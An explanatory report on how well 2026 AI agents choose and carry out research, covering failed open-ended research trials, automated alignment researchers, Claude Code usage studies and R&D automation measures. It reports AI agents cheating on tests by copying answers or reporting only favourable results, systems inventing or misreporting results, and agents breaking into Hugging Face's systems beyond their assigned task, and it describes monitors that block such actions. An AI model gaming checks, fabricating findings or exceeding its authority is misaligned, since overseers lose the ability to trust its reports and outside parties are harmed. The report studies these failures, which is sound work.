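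Each agent had $3,000 for its own use of the language model, a separate budget for GPUs, full control of a computer and access to the web. It could delegate work to copies of itself, called subagents. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a referee. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The deadline was five days, which the researchers extended by one day. They also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a clearer rewrite of the first drafts, which were hard to understand.

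The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received 2 and the TabPFN paper 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand, that its training data were small, and that the paper didn't explain what the method could do that existing ones couldn't. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, agreed from his own research that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he criticized the agent for concluding from them that no signal inside the model could work, which he called "proof by example". He also thought the alarm the agent proposed instead largely repeated published methods.

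The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Before the study, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa considered one result potentially interesting. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

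### Where the projects went wrong

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within about ten hours and kept the same basic approach after that.

The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled out all six within 14 hours. It then decided to write a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for couldn't exist, although it had days left to look for a seventh approach or test the first six on better data.

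Small experiments made this worse. Suppose a quick test on a little artificial data would detect a real effect only 30% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one failed test would then discard a correct idea 70% of the time. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each premature rejection left them with a less interesting one. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in the bandit problem, where it often settled on a button after a lucky early reward. The cause is similar, because in both cases a few observations determined the rest of the run.

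Over about 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. It pointed out that the persona agent's traits were hand-picked, and that six failed signals did not prove that no signal could work. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

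The reviewing subagent listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents tended to treat them as equally important. Its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than either human verdict and may have led the agents to think that small repairs would be enough. One of the outside tools was more lenient still and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its favourable review in their final reports, although their other reviewers disagreed.

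The persona agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the TabPFN agent about 40% of its budget, even though both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected its work again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

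The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one of the two agents used the credit it had for the best reviewing tool. This resembles goal drift on a small scale, since the agents kept their overall goal but stopped following the rules attached to it.

### How much two cases can establish

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research of this kind. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have lowered the scores. But some of the objections don't depend on the reviewers' preferences, such as the objection that six failed attempts don't prove something is impossible.

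Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with a different agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold. This agent found a real dataset in which the data changed over time, which was better than the artificial changes the first agent had mostly used. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly or write the paper. The researchers again found no new contribution. Since this agent overspent and the others underspent, their common problem seems to be poor planning of resources rather than a general tendency to stop early.

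The task may have encouraged one of the failures. Each agent had to produce a paper and could not report failure, so the easiest way to finish was to write about a negative result. The original authors had also spent months on their studies and used much more GPU time. More time alone would probably not have made the agents succeed, because they left much of their budgets unused, but an agent with different instructions might have used the time better.

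The team discloses that some of its leading members are known to doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They recruited colleagues with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. The study is good evidence that two capable models of mid-2026 could fail in similar ways on an open question, but it doesn't show what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

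### Research toward a fixed score

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better when people had already decided how to measure success. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour in small language models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

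People chose the behaviours, the models and three to five tests for each behaviour. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.4 on another gets 0.6, while one that closes 0.65 on both gets 0.65. A method that closes none of the gap on even one test gets 0 overall, so an agent can't do well by concentrating on the easiest tests.

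Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results. The software locked this text so that the agent couldn't revise its reasoning afterwards.
3. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked that the code followed the rules, and another check compared the code with the paper.
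4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agent recorded what it had tried in a memory file and began again in a fresh session.

The agents improved all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further experiment, Anthropic had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

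Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The conditions strongly favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the average human proposal closed 20% of the gap and the agents closed 85%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

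Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own. They therefore didn't need help choosing a method, at least for problems with a clear score and a large literature. They mostly chose well-known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues set the software to accept only methods that a language model judged to be novel, the novelty rating of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64, well above the 36 for human ideas.

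The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could copy test answers from a remote server or report only its most favourable results. It therefore used Claude Opus 4.8 to search about 1,600 transcripts, and found cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%), or about four for each behaviour. Even a low rate matters because the search keeps the highest score, which could come from a single undetected cheat. The unseen tests make undetected cheating less likely to explain the main results. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, since the model still tends to mention them in its reasoning, but a later model might not mention them.

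The same language model failed on both of Kirgis and colleagues' questions and succeeded on all ten of these. The most likely reason, as in TasteVal, is that results came quickly enough for the alignment agents to try about 150 methods for each behaviour. Their scaffold probably also helped by starting each attempt in a fresh session, which made it easier to abandon a failed approach. The persona and TabPFN agents could have started fresh subagents for the same purpose but rarely did. The standards of success also differed. A conference reviewer might well have rejected a variation on a published technique that the alignment study would count as a success.

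### How agents judge their own findings

An agent without a reliable outside score has to decide whether a result is real and how much it proves. Early systems often misjudged whether a result was real. One paper by the AI Scientist described a rise in a measure of error, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement". The system also sometimes invented a whole table of results for ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, when it hadn't run any. This happened partly because an early prompt required it to always include such studies. Lu and colleagues fixed the problem by telling it to report only results it had observed.

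The second version made false claims that were harder to detect. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper that claimed to use two standard programs for simulating particle collisions, but its code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. The paper could convince anyone who didn't read the code, which is why the alignment study required mini-papers to match the code before an agent could run an experiment.

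An experiment can also run correctly and still mislead because its design is flawed. Some of the AI Scientist's language models had unusually low error because the code leaked information about later words into the prediction. In Beel and colleagues' test, the system set out to compare several settings of a method for evaluating models but used the same setting every time. It also failed to rerun the standard method, yet presented the new one as better. The researchers knew this was impossible, because the new method can save energy but can't give a better evaluation. An agent could have found the error by asking why the result looked so good.

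Claude Opus 4.8 was more careful. When a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The persona agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, which overturned the main claim of its paper. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented evidence to make its paper more attractive.

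The persona paper still relied on a weak measure. For instance, the agent tested whether training had made a model more cheerful by counting words from a list of cheerful vocabulary. A model trained on cheerful text will use more of those words even if nothing else about its behaviour has changed. The agent's own reviewer had questioned such word lists, and the agent had used language models as judges in some runs, but Africa found the evidence from those judges poorly reported.

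The errors in these projects therefore range from false reports of what happened to poor decisions about what a true result means. The 2026 agents made fewer false reports, but they also had better scaffolds and instructions, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the model. Poor decisions about results are harder to fix, because deciding whether six failures justify giving up on a problem requires some idea of what else might work.

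Automated reviewers might supply some of that judgement, since they found many of the faults that mattered to the experts. If they can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training. But both papers in the study were bad, so rejecting them doesn't show that the reviewers can recognise a good one. To test that, researchers would need to give the same reviewers a mix of agents' papers and strong unpublished papers by people, with the authors' names removed.

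## Who decides what in everyday use

Most people who use an agent bring their own problem to it, so records of ordinary work show how people and models divide decisions outside tests. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have studied how their customers or their own staff use agents.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Language models read and sorted the sessions.

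1. A model reads the transcript of a session and lists every meaningful decision.
2. It labels each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. This gives the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

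On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, which set the direction, and 20% of the execution decisions. At these rates, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the person would make 7 planning and 8 execution decisions, and Claude would make the other 35.

The planning category includes the choice of approach as well as the choice of goal, so Claude's 30% share of planning doesn't mean that it chose the goal 30% of the time. A user who asks for a faster website and lets Claude decide to compress the images has handed over a planning decision but still chosen the problem. The category therefore combines several of the four levels of self-direction.

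A typical session had about four turns. Claude took around 10 actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took more actions when it made more of the decisions, with about 8 per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

### Experts set off longer runs

A model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when it breaks one.

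A novice's message typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, much less than the raw difference.

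Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate for each of the ten largest occupations was within seven percentage points of the rate for software workers.

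These results suggest that how long an agent can usefully work alone depends partly on how well someone has described the job. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the expertise and success ratings came from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a clear request and the session goes badly, the user may look less precise than she was.

Experienced users also supervise differently. An earlier Anthropic study, which CFA UK summarises, found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often. They seem to stop checking individual steps and intervene when the work is heading the wrong way, so they can give up step-by-step approval without giving up control of the plan.

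### Decisions that a classifier can miss

An automated classifier has access only to the transcript. If a team agrees at a meeting to rebuild its payment system, and one member then asks Claude to start, the team made the most important decision before the session began. Some choices inside the session are also hard to attribute. When Claude proposes three plans and recommends one, and the user types "yes", the classifier has to attribute the decision to either the user or Claude, even though the user made the final choice and Claude determined the options.

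The list may omit other decisions. For example, Claude might store customer records in a format that makes later changes difficult. If neither Claude nor the user discussed alternatives, a model reading the transcript could easily misclassify the choice as routine work.

Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code contained code changes. This check confirms the kind of work but not who decided on it. The classifiers also agreed with a stronger model in most sessions, although two models can share a mistake. Human labels would be a better check, but Anthropic says that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

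The study also leaves out Claude Code runs with no human participant, which make up a substantial share of the tool's use. For example, a program may start a run every night to look for faults. Claude's share of the planning could be higher in these runs than in interactive sessions because nobody is there to answer questions, or it could have little left to plan because a programmer wrote detailed instructions beforehand.

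### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied a similar method to its own research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a prototype, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5.

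- AL3, "collaborates": the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5, fully autonomous: the AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without any person involved.

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves at least 64% at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

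The word "leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt, so the AI chooses methods and subgoals. One case from Anthropic seems to fit this description. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure one causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. Claude planned the whole investigation, but the crashes had already made the problem obvious.

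The scale also has no separate level for an agent that finds its own problem but asks permission before acting. AL5 requires an agent both to find the problem and to work without people. So Anthropic could have agents that choose worthwhile problems and still report nothing at AL5, because it insists on approving their changes.

Anthropic's own models rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records. If they wrongly rated a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4, the true share at AL3 would be about 71%, and about 7 of the 26 points would be errors. A constant error rate of this size wouldn't explain the rise, because it would also have put February's figure above 1% if more than a tenth of the work was at AL3 then. Some of the rise could come from employees describing their work with agents more fully in August than in February, which would give the models more evidence of AI leadership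 even for identical work.

### Agents that wait for people

How much of the work a model does is a poor guide to who directs that work. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing that work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that in August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

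Agents may be idle for many of those hours. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include this waiting, agents are active for only about 1.2 of them. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and they identify human attention as the bottleneck.

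An agent might wait because it doesn't know what to do next, because the company requires approval, or because its user is away. Only the first reason is evidence of a limit on self-guidance, but total waiting time includes all three.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The definition concerns the ability to complete assigned tasks, so a system could meet it without having any research taste.

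The agents also often need help with the assignment. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't show how much each intervention contributed, since supplying a forgotten password would count the same as pointing out that an experiment tests the wrong hypothesis.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents wrote by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Very little of the text was high-level planning. That share would probably be small even if the agents did the planning, because a decision takes few words. An agent could choose the next month's project in one paragraph and then write 10,000 lines of code for it. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence of who decides.

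### Surveys of staff and an outside assessment

Companies have also asked their employees what the models can do. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

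A larger poll avoids only some of these problems. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People find it hard to estimate how long a job would have taken under conditions they no longer work in, and polling more people doesn't remove an error they all share.

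METR later had much closer access to Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unpublished results and interviews with staff. As Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, and autonomous contributions did not yet drive the work. Research can therefore speed up considerably while people still choose its direction.

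Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### AI Village and Project Vend

Some public trials let the agents decide more by giving them a loose goal. In AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, several models each control a computer and talk to one another in a shared chat while the public watches. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The agents chose Helen Keller International and raised about $2,000 in all, some of it for a second charity. They decided which charity to support and how to raise the money, but the organisers had decided that they should raise money, and viewers could offer advice in the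 chat.

In some later periods the organisers let the agents choose their own goals, which comes closer to testing the fourth level of self-direction. But the request to have a goal still comes from outside, as in Szeider's study, and an agent that reads its neighbours' plans may copy one. Running the same period several times with each agent alone would help separate a model's own tendencies from the group's influence.

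Project Vend was a real counterpart to the simulated business in Vending-Bench. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent had to make a profit by choosing stock, finding suppliers and setting prices, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money overall, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

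The shop's plans often began with its customers. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent began to stock what it called speciality metal items. It could have refused, and in that sense it chose this line of business. But it was weak at judging whether a suggestion served its existing goal. The shop's results improved in a second phase, which Anthropic ran with newer models and better tools. The company credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, so part of the better judgement came from the scaffold.

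### Actions outside the assigned scope

An agent can also choose too much for itself. In July 2026, agents taking part in a security evaluation at OpenAI went beyond their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and strengthened its controls.

An agent can exceed its limits while pursuing an objective that someone assigned, so breaking into an outside system is weaker evidence of independent goals than it seems. If an agent breaks into another company's systems to do better in a test, it keeps the objective it was given but chooses a subgoal that nobody authorised, which is close to reward hacking. The break-in shows persistence and a serious failure to respect limits, but not that the agent could have picked a worthwhile objective for itself.

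An agent can have either ability without the other. It may find a way round every obstacle without assessing whether the goal is worth reaching, or judge problems well but give up at the first error message. The risks differ too, since better research taste would not by itself stop an agent from exceeding its authority.

Companies' monitoring records give some idea of how often agents attempt actions the companies forbid. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Not all of these were cases of an agent exceeding its task, because a cautious monitor also blocks harmless actions and a user may have requested something forbidden. The count also excludes any forbidden actions the monitor missed.

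### Why few logs show a model choosing the problem

People usually open an agent with a task already in mind. They rarely ask it which problem to spend the next three months on, so few sessions could show whether it would answer well. Suppose 1% of Claude Code users left every planning decision to Claude, and it made all of them very well. If Claude made 30% of the planning decisions in the remaining sessions, its average share would rise only to 30.7%. So even if usage records show no cases of models choosing problems, that is weak evidence that they can't.

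Training and product design may also discourage models from trying. Developers reward a model for doing what the user asked, and most users would object if an agent told to fix a button started a different project. In the earlier Anthropic study, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It may have been uncertain about the work, or it may have learned to leave certain decisions to the user.

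Anthropic reports from its own experience that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, and it lists deciding which problems matter as one of the strengths people still have. This is the view of staff who work with the models daily, and it is consistent with models' modest scores at judging research proposals. Anthropic also compared models' next steps with researchers' at 129 moments in real sessions, but the models were only continuing an investigation that was already under way.

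A log would be more informative if it recorded models' unprompted suggestions and what happened to them. If Claude, while fixing a button, remarked that the whole payment page was losing customers, researchers could check whether the user acted on the remark and whether sales improved. They would also need to follow up on ignored suggestions, because a user may ignore a good one for lack of time.
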